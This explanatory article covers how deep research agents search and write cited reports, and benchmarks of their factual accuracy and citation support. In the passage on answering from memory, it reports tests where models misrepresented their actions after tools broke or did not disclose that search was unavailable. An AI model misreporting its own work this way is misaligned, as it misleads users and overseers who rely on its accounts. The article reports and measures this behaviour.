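# Deep research agents: their strength on niche topics and their failures on contaminated web pages

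## How a deep research agent answers a question

A deep research agent is an AI system that answers a question by searching the web many times, reading the pages it finds and writing a long report with citations. Google began offering one under that name in December 2024, and OpenAI followed two months later. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity now include such a mode. These agents are most useful on obscure subjects, such as a small museum or a minor battle, where a chatbot that answers from memory has little information. But the report depends on what is on the web, and language models now write many of the pages there.

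### Memory, search and retrieval

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large collection of writing by having it repeatedly predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) and adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, after each batch of predictions. The trained model keeps only what its parameters allow it to reproduce from the documents, which researchers call its parametric memory. A model can use parametric memory to give the year the First World War began because a great many training documents contain it.

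A closed-book answer relies on parametric memory alone. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) list three problems with relying on this memory: developers cannot easily extend or correct it, it is hard to see where an answer came from, and the model may hallucinate. A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or unsupported, so an unsupported guess counts even if it is correct. The risk is greatest on niche topics, also called sparse or long-tail topics, which appear rarely in the training data.

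A search engine keeps an index, a copy of the pages its software has visited, arranged for fast look-up. When a query arrives, the engine finds matching pages, and a component called the ranker orders them. The engine then returns a list of titles and addresses, each with a snippet, a line or two from the page. The order matters because most automated systems use only the top of the list, commonly the first ten results.

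Retrieval joins the two. It means finding documents outside the model and putting their text in front of it before it answers. The system that Lewis and colleagues built shows the steps in a simple form. They cut a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of about 100 words. One neural network turned each passage $z$ into a list of numbers $d(z)$, and a second turned the question $x$ into a list $q(x)$ of the same length. The ranker then scored each passage by multiplying the two lists together term by term and adding up the products:

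$$p(z \mid x) \propto \exp\big(d(z)^\top q(x)\big)$$

Passages whose numbers line up with the question's numbers come first. The system took the best five or ten, attached each one to the question, and had a language model with 400 million parameters write an answer $y$. In the version that uses one passage for the whole answer, the probability of an answer is a weighted sum over those passages:

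$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{top-}k} p(z \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, z)$$

The sum gives passages that the ranker scores highly more influence on the answer. Most current systems skip the sum and paste all the passages into the model's context window, the text it can take in at one time.

A model that retrieves passages can still answer from its parametric memory. On one set of questions, Lewis and colleagues' system gave the right answer 11.8% of the time when no passage it had retrieved contained that answer. When the system wrote about Hemingway, the passages influenced the first word of each book title, and then their influence faded. The model without retrieval completed the title *The Sun Also Rises* when given only the words "The Sun". A sentence in a retrieval-backed answer can therefore come from a page or from memory, and its wording doesn't show which.

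### The loop, step by step

That system searched once. A deep research agent searches, looks at what came back and chooses its next move accordingly. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, give a compact notation for this. At every moment the agent has a research state $s$, which contains its current plan, the evidence it has gathered and any notes or drafts. At step $t$ it chooses an action on the basis of the state so far:

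$$a_t = \pi(s_{t-1}), \qquad a_t \in \{\text{Plan, Search, Read, Analyse, Synthesise}\}$$

The action produces an output $o_t$, and the agent updates the state:

$$s_t = U(s_{t-1}, a_t, o_t)$$

After the last step, $T$, it writes the report from the final state: $r = G(s_T)$.

In most agents, $\pi$ is the language model itself, which receives the state as text and generates a command. $G$ is the same model or a second one, with instructions to write the answer. $U$ is the rule for what the agent keeps. It deserves more attention than it usually gets, because most pages are far longer than the notes the agent keeps from them.

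A typical run begins with a plan. *Deep Research*, a survey by Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), distinguishes agents that split the question into independent sub-questions and pursue them in parallel from agents that let each sub-question depend on the last answer. A less common design explores a tree of possible paths and backs out of the poor ones. The agent then runs searches, which return titles, addresses and snippets, and fetches the full text of pages that look useful. It takes notes, compares them with the plan, and searches again where it finds a gap. It stops when the model judges the evidence sufficient or the run hits a limit on time or tool use.

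The length of this process varies widely. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, an account of the research mode in its Claude chatbot, describes prompts that assign one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls to a simple fact, and more than ten agents to a complex question. Anthropic wrote these rules because its early agents were bad at judging how much effort a question needed; some launched 50 helpers for a simple query. Compared with a chat, a single agent used about four times as many tokens in Anthropic's data, and a team of agents about fifteen times as many.

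Synthesis and citation come last, though agents attach citations at different points. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes a system whose page-reading components output snippets with source labels that stay with the text. Anthropic's system writes the report first, and a separate citation agent then goes through the report and the documents to find where citations belong. With Anthropic's approach, a sentence written from parametric memory can be given a source afterwards if one of the documents happens to agree with it. Labeling snippets as pages are read makes this less likely.

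Search and Read produce outputs $o_t$ containing text from outside, while the outputs of Plan, Analyse and Synthesise are text the model wrote itself. Both go into the same state, and the final step cannot tell them apart unless the notes label them. The report depends on the web only through $s_T$. If the agent reads a fact at step 6 and drops it from its notes at step 7, the fact can then come only from parametric memory, so on a niche topic it usually won't appear in the report.

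### A small-town library

In an invented example, someone asks how the public library in Alder Fork, a town of 2,000 people, began and why it moved. Few training documents mention the town, so the model learned almost nothing about it in training. A run might go like this.

| Step | Action | What comes back | What the agent holds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing | The question |
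| 1 | Plan | Three sub-questions: who founded the library, who paid, why it moved | Question and plan |
| 2 | Search "Alder Fork public library history" | Ten results; one snippet has the library "serving readers since 1911" | Plan, ten snippets, a provisional date |
| 3 | Read the town's own page | A Ladies' Reading Circle started the library; it moved to Main Street "after the flood" | 1911, the Circle, a flood without a year |
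| 4 | Analyse | Two gaps: which flood, and whose money | The same notes and two open questions |
| 5 | Search "Alder Fork Ladies' Reading Circle" | A scanned newsletter from the county historical society, and little else | The notes and the newsletter's address |
| 6 | Read the newsletter | The Circle lent books from a shop from 1911; a mill owner's bequest paid for a building, which opened in 1914 | Two founding dates and an explanation of the difference |
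| 7 | Search "Alder Fork flood library" | A newspaper column about the flood of 1936 | The notes and the column's address |
| 8 | Read the column | Water ruined the building in March 1936; the library reopened on Main Street in 1937 | A dated answer to each sub-question, with sources |
| 9 | Synthesise | An outline: lending 1911, building 1914, flood 1936, move 1937 | Outline, notes, and one gap: the size of the bequest |

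The loop makes step 5 possible. Nobody could have written that query at the start, because the name of the Reading Circle appears only on a page that the agent read at step 3. An agent that fixed all its queries in advance would have sent three variations on "Alder Fork library" and probably got the same ten results three times. Shi and colleagues object to parallel planning in general because it treats sub-questions as independent, when the later ones often depend on the answers to the earlier ones.

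Running several agents at once brings back a version of the same problem. Suppose a lead agent assigns the founding to one helper and the move to another. In the system Anthropic described, helpers could not coordinate with each other, and the lead agent waited for a whole batch to finish before acting on the findings. If the second helper found the Reading Circle's name, the first would not have it until the next round. Anthropic's design gained speed and breadth, which help more with a question that has many separate parts than with a chain of clues like this one.

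The agent's notes matter as much as its searches. If it had summarised the newsletter as "building opened 1914", the report would have had 1911 from the town and 1914 from the historical society, with no explanation for the difference. The agent would have had to pick one date or hedge. Short summaries tend to leave out details like the borrowed shop, which resolves the conflict.

### Closed-book, one-pass, deep search, deep research

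The same notation shows how a deep research agent differs from simpler methods. A closed-book answer is $G(s_0)$, which the model writes with only the question as input. For Alder Fork, it might confidently describe a Carnegie grant in 1908, since Andrew Carnegie paid for many American town libraries and the pattern is common in training text. A one-pass search answer uses a single round of search, with no planning or follow-up. The search would stop at about step 2 or 3 in the table, and the model would report that the library opened in 1911, which is half right.

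| Kind of answer | Rounds of search | Who chooses what to look up | Typical output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book answer | None | Nobody | Any length, from memory |
| One-pass search answer | One | The user's question largely fixes it | A short answer with links |
| Deep search | Many | The agent, step by step | One fact, or a short list |
| Deep research | Many | The agent, step by step | A long report with citations |

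Deep search agents and deep research agents are easy to confuse, and the literature distinguishes them in different ways. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) give both the same three tools, for searching, fetching a page and stopping, and distinguish them by goal. A deep search agent looks for a specific fact that is often hard to find. It typically fails by stopping too early or relying on search snippets without opening the page. A deep research agent has to reconcile many sources and organise them into a report. It typically fails by overlooking contradictions, drifting from the question or filling gaps in the evidence from parametric memory.

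Shi and colleagues treat what they call agentic search as the first phase of deep research and the integrated report as the second. *DEEPWEB-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition. It counts any multi-step gathering of evidence as deep search, and reserves the term deep research for tasks where the agent must also derive something that no page states, such as an estimate calculated from several company filings.

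Yu and colleagues' division by goal is the most useful for following evidence into a report because it depends on whether the agent writes a report at all, but it leaves some awkward cases. OpenAI published a trace in which its deep research agent was asked which nano-compound was studied in the one article from a 2012 conference's proceedings that never mentions plasmons. The agent searched, ran into pages it could not load, considered cached copies, narrowed the field to a few papers and continued searching. This task was deep search, although the product was called deep research. Anthropic's example, finding every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, is harder to classify. It requires hundreds of facts and almost no synthesis, so by its goal it is a very large deep search.

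A chatbot that answers from memory has still given a closed-book answer if it adds a link it also recalled from memory. A chatbot that runs three follow-up searches before writing two paragraphs has gone beyond one pass, but it has not done deep research because it has not written a report.

### Passing documents on, or compressing them

Agents that follow the loop can still differ in how much they process a page between reading it and writing the report. DeerFlow, an open-source framework from ByteDance, has close to the simplest design. Zhu and colleagues, who inspected the code and logs of two frameworks, describe it as a pipeline with three roles. A planner divides the task, a researcher searches with queries that stay near the original wording, and a reporter receives the researcher's observations, which still contain the retrieved documents. The reporter then selects what to use from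 this large body of material at the end.

*WebThinker* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that interleaves reasoning, searching and writing. When the main reasoning model lacks information, it calls a separate explorer, which runs its own searches, follows links from page to page and returns a concise answer. The pages it visits go into a document memory. Once the main model has enough for a section, it sends a writing instruction to an assistant model, which drafts or revises the text using the current report and the most relevant documents from the memory. Two more tools check and edit the report, so new evidence can change existing sections.

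The main model steers the research but does not take the draft report as direct input. It tracks progress through its own chain of reasoning. The assistant writes the report and receives only the top few documents for each instruction. In the Alder Fork case, the main model might retain only "founded 1911, building 1914", while the assistant, asked for a section on the founding, receives the newsletter and can restore the detail about the shop. If the newsletter ranks too low in the memory for that instruction, the assistant does not receive it and the report omits the shop.

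*Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* describes a third layout, between these two. An orchestrator hands out tasks, reader agents extract snippets from pages, an aggregator merges the snippets for each task into a mini-report, and a writer combines the mini-reports. A fact from a web page is therefore rewritten twice before the writer rewrites it again. Each rewriting saves space in the context window but can lose a qualification or a source.

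The evidence does not settle whether less compression is better. A writer given more raw text misses less of what the readers found, but it also has more irrelevant text while writing. Zhu and colleagues suggest that WebThinker's extra steps can discard misleading material, though in some runs that material survived and reappeared at the writing stage. The choice of language model also affects the comparison, so the layout alone does not predict the result.

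### From one search to many

The 2020 system by Lewis and colleagues retrieved from a fixed copy of Wikipedia and answered short questions. Its owners could replace the index when facts changed, without retraining the model. The system could not decide to search again.

In December 2021, OpenAI's *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave the language model GPT-3 a text-only browser that sent its queries to the Bing search engine. At each turn the model received a written summary of the situation and replied with one command: search, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase, go back, quote a passage, or finish. Each turn started with a fresh context, so the summary was the model's only memory of earlier steps. This loop is a simple form of the research state and its update rule. Whenever the model quoted a passage, the system saved the extract with the page's title and domain. At the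 end, the model wrote a paragraph from the question and those quotes. GPT-3 could not use the browser without training, so the researchers collected around 6,000 examples of people using it and about 21,500 human comparisons between pairs of answers.

WebGPT wrote paragraph-length answers, but longer articles needed a plan. In February 2024, Shao, Jiang and colleagues at Stanford introduced a system called STORM to address this in *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models*. They had noticed that a model asked to generate questions about a topic tends to produce basic ones about what, when and where. STORM therefore looks up Wikipedia articles on related topics and derives several perspectives from their tables of contents. For the opening ceremony of an Olympic Games, one perspective might be that of an event planner, who would ask about transport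 and budgets. Each perspective guides a simulated conversation between a writer and an expert whose answers come from web searches. With five perspectives plus a general one, and up to five rounds each, STORM can ask up to thirty questions before writing. It then drafts an outline from the model's parametric memory, revises it using the conversations, and writes the sections with citations.

Commercial products arrived soon after, beginning with Google's, announced on 11 December 2024 (Citron, 2024, *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini*). The user enters a question, revises or approves a research plan, and waits a few minutes while the agent repeatedly searches and reads. OpenAI followed on 2 February 2025 with an agent that runs for 5 to 30 minutes (OpenAI, 2025, *Introducing deep research*). OpenAI had trained a version of its o3 model on difficult browsing tasks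 by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Much of the agent's search strategy is therefore in the model's parameters, whereas DeerFlow and STORM specify more of theirs in prompts and program code. Anthropic described its own system in June 2025, and Google opened its agent to outside developers that December (Haas and Basu Mallick, 2025, *Build with Gemini Deep Research*). By February 2026, users of OpenAI's agent could restrict its searches to sites they trust and interrupt a run to redirect it.

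Since then, the line between deep research and ordinary chatbot search has blurred, though the research modes still exist under their own names. In October 2026, the technology podcast network TWiT.tv put one question about fitting a heat pump in a Sacramento house to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity in their research modes, with ChatGPT's regular web search as the control (*Is AI Deep Research Worth the Wait?*, 2026). Regular search is now close enough to the research modes to make a sensible control. Google Search has moved in the same direction. *Google Drops Gemini Label From AI Mode Header* (Schwartz, 2026) reported in November that Google had extended Gemini 4 Carbon, previously reserved for its most expensive plan, to Pro subscribers in AI Mode, the part of Google Search where a model writes the answer. Google also removed the model's name from the top of the page, so users can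 no longer see there which model is answering.

Xie and colleagues note that people increasingly use command-line coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, for research on the open web, and they ran all nine systems in their test through one of these two. A coding agent that makes forty searches, keeps notes in a file and writes a cited report is effectively a deep research agent. Conversely, when ChatGPT's deep research mode looks up a library's opening hours, it is doing an ordinary search, only more slowly.

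## Factual accuracy and citations, with and without web search

Web search can make an answer's claims more accurate and give readers pages to check them against. Researchers have tested both effects, often by running the same model with and without search. The error rates they report for a single model vary greatly between tests, partly because some tests count false claims and others count claims that the cited source doesn't support.

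### Truth, support and existence

A claim is true if it matches the facts, regardless of its citation. It is supported if the cited page states or plainly implies it. The cited page exists if a reader could find a document that matches the citation. A page must exist to support a claim, but a claim can be true even if the cited page doesn't support it or doesn't exist.

A report on the invented Alder Fork library could contain all six possible combinations:

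| Claim and citation | True? | Does the source exist? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Reading Circle began lending in 1911 (historical society newsletter) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The building opened in 1914 (the town's own page) | Yes | Yes | No, the page has no date for the building |
| A flood ruined the building in 1936 (*A Centennial History of Alder Fork*) | Yes | No, the model made up the title | No |
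| The flood came in 1938 (a genealogy blog with that date) | No | Yes | Yes |
| A Carnegie grant paid for the building (historical society newsletter) | No | Yes | No, the newsletter describes a mill owner's bequest |
| A Carnegie grant paid for the building (a made-up letter of 1908) | No | No | No |

Checking citations won't catch the mistake about the 1938 flood, because the agent reported its source accurately and the error is in the blog itself. The 1914 date is correct, but the linked page doesn't mention it.

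Some citations are harder to classify. Suppose the report states that the town had no library for at least nine months, and cites the newspaper column. The column gives only the two dates, March 1936 and 1937, so the reader must do the subtraction, but it still supports the claim because the conclusion follows from the page alone. If a sentence gives both the founding date and the donor, and the page gives only the date, the page supports half of the sentence. For this reason, evaluators usually split answers into single claims before grading them. If a page disappeared after the agent read it, the model didn't invent the source, but the reader still can't check it.

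For any set of cited claims, let $M$ be the share whose source does not exist and $R$ the share whose source is real but doesn't back the claim. The unsupported share is then

$$U = M + R$$

The share of false claims can be higher or lower than $U$. For example, an agent that faithfully cites inaccurate pages has a low $U$ but makes many false claims.

### The same questions with browsing on and off

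OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), the safety document released with the model, includes one of the clearer comparisons of factual accuracy with and without web browsing. OpenAI gave several models the same prompts in both conditions, using two public benchmarks, LongFact and FActScore. LongFact consists of questions that a language model wrote about either broad concepts or specific objects, such as people or places. FActScore consists of requests for biographies of notable people.

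OpenAI's o3 model then acted as an LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's output. It listed the factual claims in each answer and used its own browser to check them in batches of ten, marking each claim true, false or unsure. The table shows the percentage of claims with errors, first without browsing and then with it.

| Model | LongFact, concepts | LongFact, objects | FActScore, biographies |
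|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1 → 0.7 | 1.4 → 0.8 | 3.7 → 1.0 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.9 → 0.6 | 1.8 → 0.8 | 3.7 → 1.0 |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.9 → 0.9 | 3.1 → 1.9 | 7.8 → 2.1 |
| o3 | 5.9 → 4.5 | 7.9 → 5.1 | 24.2 → 5.7 |
| o4-mini | 2.3 → 3.1 | 9.6 → 4.1 | 37.7 → 5.1 |

For every model, browsing reduced errors most on biographies. It removed about three quarters of gpt-5-thinking's errors there, but only about a third of its errors on concepts. Biographies are made of dates, employers and birthplaces that may appear on only a few pages, and models recall such rare facts poorly. Search also narrowed the differences between topics, reducing o3's ratio of biography errors to concept errors from four to about 1.3. With browsing, o4-mini did slightly worse on concepts, though the difference is small enough to be noise.

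GPT-4o, an older model that OpenAI tested only without browsing, got 5.6% of its claims wrong on biographies, almost the same as o3's 5.7% with browsing. So search helped o3 a great deal partly because o3 was unusually inaccurate without it.

This test measures only whether claims are true, because the judge checked them against what it found on the web, not against the answer's own citations. The judge also searched the same web as the models it was grading, so if both found a page with a false date, the judge would probably have marked that date true.

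The benchmark topics were also fairly easy. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) note in *HALLUHARD* that benchmarks like LongFact tend to use topics with extensive web coverage. On prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations, with browsing on, OpenAI found errors in 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims and 12.7% of o3's. Those figures come from another LLM judge, which agreed with human checkers on 75% of claims.

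Web search helps more on short questions. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with one short answer each, OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking answered 55% correctly without the web. Fan and colleagues reported 95.1% for the same model with web search. About 3% of the benchmark's answers are wrong, so there is almost no room left for improvement. Retrieval solves this kind of question, where the model only has to find one page that contains the whole answer.

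OpenAI's later tests are harder to compare with these. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) still reports separate results with browsing on for GPT-5.2 Thinking, but its prompts represent ChatGPT conversations instead of coming from LongFact and FActScore. With browsing, the model got fewer than 1% of its claims wrong in each of five fields, including law, tax and current events.

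OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant* (2026), a launch post from March, reports errors with and without web search, but only as changes from earlier models. On medical, legal and financial prompts, the error rate fell by 26.8% with search and 19.7% without it. On conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, it fell by 22.5% and 9.6%. These results imply that search's advantage grew, because the ratio of errors with search to errors without it fell by about 9% on the first set ($0.732 / 0.803 \approx 0.91$) and about 14% on the second. The post doesn't give the error rates needed to calculate how large that advantage is.

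OpenAI tested its August and September 2026 models on prompts chosen because they were likely to cause errors, and did not report separate results with and without browsing. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August card, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports another substantial drop. Accuracy has kept improving, but these figures don't show whether the gains came from better searching or better recall.

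A model may also answer from memory without the user knowing. When OpenAI gave models browsing tasks with broken tools, o3 misrepresented what it had done in 61% of cases and gpt-5-thinking in 11%. For the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI ran a simpler test in which the task needed search but search was unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to disclose this in its final message ten times as often as Astra.

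### The FACTS scores

Google DeepMind's FACTS suite tests models with and without search, but on different questions. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports a "Parametric" score for questions that models answer from memory and a "Search" score for questions they answer with a search tool. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4 and 83.8, GPT-5 scored 55.8 and 77.7, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6 and 73.2. Because the questions differ, the gaps of 7, 22 and 43 points don't measure how much search helped each model.

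The scores with and without web search come from different questions. The Parametric set has 2,104 questions about things many users want to know, deliberately drawn from the least frequent of those topics. Every answer is on Wikipedia. The researchers tested the candidate questions on five open-weight models (models anyone can download) without search, and kept only those that all five got wrong.

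The Search set has 1,884 questions in four groups. Human raters wrote one group so that no single search would give the answer. Programs generated the rest from Wikipedia and from Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things. One question identifies a drug only by its database number and asks in which month of 2017 the European Medicines Agency gave it a special status. The researchers then dropped every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without search. The two sets also had different LLM judges.

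The gap between the scores probably understates what search adds. The Search questions were filtered to be hard to answer from memory, and many require combining several facts, so closed-book scores on them would likely be lower than the Parametric scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro used search to find the first-draft answers to the Parametric questions, each supported by a Wikipedia page, so models with a search tool should do very well on that set.

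The suite contains one direct comparison. About half of the Search set consists of "two-hop" questions, which replace a name with a description, so that "the birthplace of John Lennon" becomes "the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse". Before the final filtering, the Gemini models then available answered 30% of these correctly without search and 38% with it. That 8-point gain is much smaller than the 40 points on SimpleQA, perhaps because a model has to work out whom the question is about before it can search for the fact. Newer models handle two-hop questions much better, judging by Gemini 3 Pro's 83.8 on the whole set.

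In their detailed results, Cheng and colleagues also report how often each model declined to answer. Subtracting the declined and correct shares from 100% leaves the approximate share of wrong answers, which shows whether models tend to decline or answer wrongly when they don't know.

| Model | From memory: right / declined / wrong (%) | With search: right / declined / wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 / 1.4 / 22.2 | 83.8 / 4.4 / 11.8 |
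| GPT-5 | 55.8 / 13.3 / 30.9 | 77.7 / 9.1 / 13.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6 / 14.0 / 55.4 | 73.2 / 16.9 / 9.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 / 67.6 / 16.4 | 67.9 / 22.5 / 9.6 |

From memory, GPT-5 mini was right about half as often as Claude Opus 4.5, but wrong far less often because it declined to answer two thirds of the questions. Someone who would rather have no answer than a false one might prefer GPT-5 mini. Scores across all 15 models differed less with search, ranging from 60.0 to 83.8, compared with 15.8 to 76.4 from memory.

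All the models used Brave as their search engine and averaged three to five searches per question, far fewer than in a deep research run. The answers were also short. Benchmarks for full reports grade coverage and analysis as well as the accuracy of single facts.

### Invented references and unsupported claims

Models that write from memory invent sources as well as facts. In a study published in *Nature* in February 2026, Asai and colleagues tested OpenScholar, a system that searches 45 million open-access papers before it answers a scientific question. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, invented 78 to 90% of its citations when it answered without retrieval. Sixteen scientists compared the systems' answers with expert-written ones. They preferred OpenScholar's answers 51% of the time, GPT-4o's own answers 32% of the time, and the answers GPT-4o wrote inside the OpenScholar system 70% of the time. Retrieval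 therefore made a large difference to the same model, although a scientist can prefer an answer because it covers more ground, without checking every reference.

Newer models invent fewer references from memory, but still a lot. Asai also tested GPT-5, according to Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less Than Previous Models Do*. Without internet access, it fabricated or muddled 39% of its citations, half as many as GPT-4o. Some of these were presumably real papers with the wrong details attached.

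Fan and colleagues separated errors in references from errors in content. Their benchmark, HalluHard, has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and computer code. The models had to cite sources for their factual claims. Another language model played the user and asked two follow-up questions, so each conversation had three answers. For the three fields other than code, the researchers sampled up to five claims from each answer. An LLM judge looked for each cited source, read its full text (including PDFs) and checked whether the reference was correct and whether the source backed the claim. A claim counted as hallucinated if it failed either check. For code, a whole answer counted as hallucinated if it included a package, import or function that does not exist.

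By this measure, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated 60.0% of the time without search and 30.2% with it. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, the rates were 53.8% and 38.2%. Search didn't help in every domain. With search, GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate rose from 33.5% to 35.6% on legal cases, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 25.7% to 29.0% on code. On medical guidelines, however, Claude's rate fell from 85.6% to 29.2%.

The results for research questions can be split into $M$ and $R$. Fan and colleagues report the total rate and the rate of reference failures, which include references with wrong details. Subtracting the second from the first gives the share of claims with a sound reference that doesn't support them.

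| Model and setting | Reference wrong or missing, $M$ | Sound reference, no support, $R$ | Total, $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

Search nearly eliminated bad references for both models, which makes sense because a system that has just opened a page can copy its title and address instead of recalling them. But for GPT-5.2 Thinking, almost all of the improvement came from fixing references. The share of all its claims that had a real source but weren't supported by it barely moved, from 47.2% to 46.2%. This comparison slightly understates the benefit of search, since many claims that used to have no real source now had one. Among claims with a sound reference, the unsupported share fell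 from about two thirds to about half for GPT-5.2 Thinking, and from about three quarters to one quarter for Claude Opus 4.5.

Fan and colleagues attribute part of the problem to PDFs. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from search results, so the models could cite a paper without having read most of it. The researchers also think the two models' choice of sources explains much of the difference between them. Claude cited more encyclopedic pages, and GPT more often retrieved research papers. Because the test measures only whether a source supports the claim, a model that cites an encyclopedia may score better than one that cites the original research, even though a specialist would prefer the research.

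In one example, a model claimed that SimpleQA includes time-sensitive questions and cited the paper that introduced the benchmark. The citation led to the right paper, but SimpleQA's questions were meant to have answers that would not change over time. A reader who only checked that the link worked would have accepted the claim.

HalluHard's judge makes mistakes too. On about 120 claims that two graduate students also checked, it agreed with them 97% of the time about references and 88% about content, so a rate of 30% is approximate. Judge errors can't explain the gap between HalluHard's figures and OpenAI's, though. GPT-5.2 Thinking got fewer than 1% of its claims wrong with browsing in OpenAI's test on legal and regulatory prompts, but hallucinated 35.6% of the time with search on HalluHard's legal questions. HalluHard's total includes true claims with bad citations, which OpenAI would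 not have counted, and its questions were harder by design, while OpenAI used typical ones. Nobody has run both measures on the same answers, so it is unclear how much each factor contributes.

Mistakes also spread within a conversation. In the three fields with citations, hallucination rates rose in later answers, and between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer reappeared later. The model takes its earlier text, including any errors, as input. A deep research agent that keeps notes and drafts in its research state can have the same problem.

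In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions about obscure things and things they had made up. In art and research, they could compare the two directly, setting works by little-known artists in local galleries against invented artworks, and papers with fewer than 50 citations against invented titles. The models often declined to answer about the invented items but guessed about the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that an invented title leaves no trace in the training data, while an obscure one leaves just enough to make a guess worthwhile. A closed-book model that had seen Alder Fork's name a few times, and nothing else about the town, would likewise have just enough to guess about its library.

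### Citations in public search tools

Ordinary search products have the same weakness. In March 2025, researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and URL. The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Grok 3 often cited URLs that led to error pages. These results are dated because the companies have since replaced the models in all of these tools. The test also measured whether a tool could identify a source, not whether its claims were true.

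Broken links are the easiest citation failure to fix, because a program can check whether a page loads. Unsupported claims are harder to fix. In a 2026 study of Google's AI Overviews, the answers that appear above the links on its search page, researchers found that about one claim in nine had no support in the cited pages. The links for these claims worked, and some of the claims may well have been true, so a reader would have to open and read the pages to find them.

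## Long reports: coverage, depth and analysis

A long report can consist entirely of true, well-cited sentences and still leave out much of the subject, misread the question or argue badly. Researchers have therefore built separate tests for long reports, and in these tests search helps less reliably than it does on questions about single facts.

### How graders score a report

Two good reports on the same question may share hardly any sentences, so a grader can't just compare a report with a reference answer. Instead, an LLM judge usually scores the report on each item of a rubric, a checklist of what a good report should do. A rubric can cover organisation and analysis, but the judge may miss subtle errors because of gaps in its knowledge of the field, and it may reward a report for looking thorough.

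Claim checking, the method HalluHard uses, catches unsupported statements, but a report that leaves out the main point loses nothing.

A grader needs a reference to catch omissions. The reference can be a list of the facts a full report should contain, or a knowledge tree, in which each fact branches off a broader one. The score depends on how many of these facts appear in the report. If the reference for Alder Fork's library came from a short encyclopedia entry, an agent that found the mill owner's bequest in the newsletter might get no credit for including it. False statements also don't lower the score unless the grader checks for them separately.

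Some benchmarks ask for a list or table that a program can grade, instead of a written report. This removes most of the judge's discretion, but it does not test the writing.

### Reports from memory and reports from search

*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, combines a rubric with claim checking. Specialists took 50 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions that experts wrote to test AI, and rewrote each as a request for a report, removing anything that gave away the answer. They also listed the points an adequate report should cover, and the judge received this list along with the report.

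The rubric has the same 101 items for every task. GPT-5.2 marked each item from 1 to 10, and these marks combine into five scores for report quality: fulfilment of the request, soundness of the analysis, structure, format and style, and ethics. Two more scores, for the integrity and sufficiency of the information, come from claim checks by GPT-5-mini. It also checks sentences without a citation. For example, if a report cites a source for a solar cell's record efficiency and explains the record in the next sentence, GPT-5-mini tests the explanation against the same source.

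To check the judges' reliability, Han and colleagues collected two expert ratings for each of 45 reports. When five LLM judges gave only an overall impression, their scores had an average correlation of 0.63 with the experts' (1 would be perfect agreement). Giving the judges detailed rubric items hardly changed this, at 0.64. Giving them specialists' notes on what a good answer to each question would contain raised it to 0.73, fairly close to the 0.81 between the experts themselves.

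The table gives the results for four families of systems. "Fast" models answered directly, and "reasoning" models thought before answering. Of the other two families, one added ordinary web search and the other added a full research mode. The quality column is the average of the five quality scores, and the overall column is the average of all seven scores.

| System | Request | Analysis | Quality (five scores) | Integrity | Sufficiency | Overall |
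|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | | | | | | |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.66 | 5.20 | 6.16 | 1.23 | 4.20 | 5.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.81 | 5.46 | 6.40 | 1.35 | 3.99 | 5.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.94 | 5.44 | 6.53 | 2.33 | 4.50 | 5.64 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.30 | 4.85 | 5.99 | 1.07 | 3.13 | 4.88 |
| **Reasoning** | | | | | | |
| Qwen3-235B | 5.03 | 5.32 | 6.45 | 1.14 | 3.90 | 5.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.96 | 5.74 | 6.69 | 2.30 | 4.40 | 5.74 |
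| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.08 | 5.70 | 6.64 | 2.27 | 4.22 | 5.67 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.54 | 6.21 | 6.99 | 2.11 | 4.16 | 5.89 |
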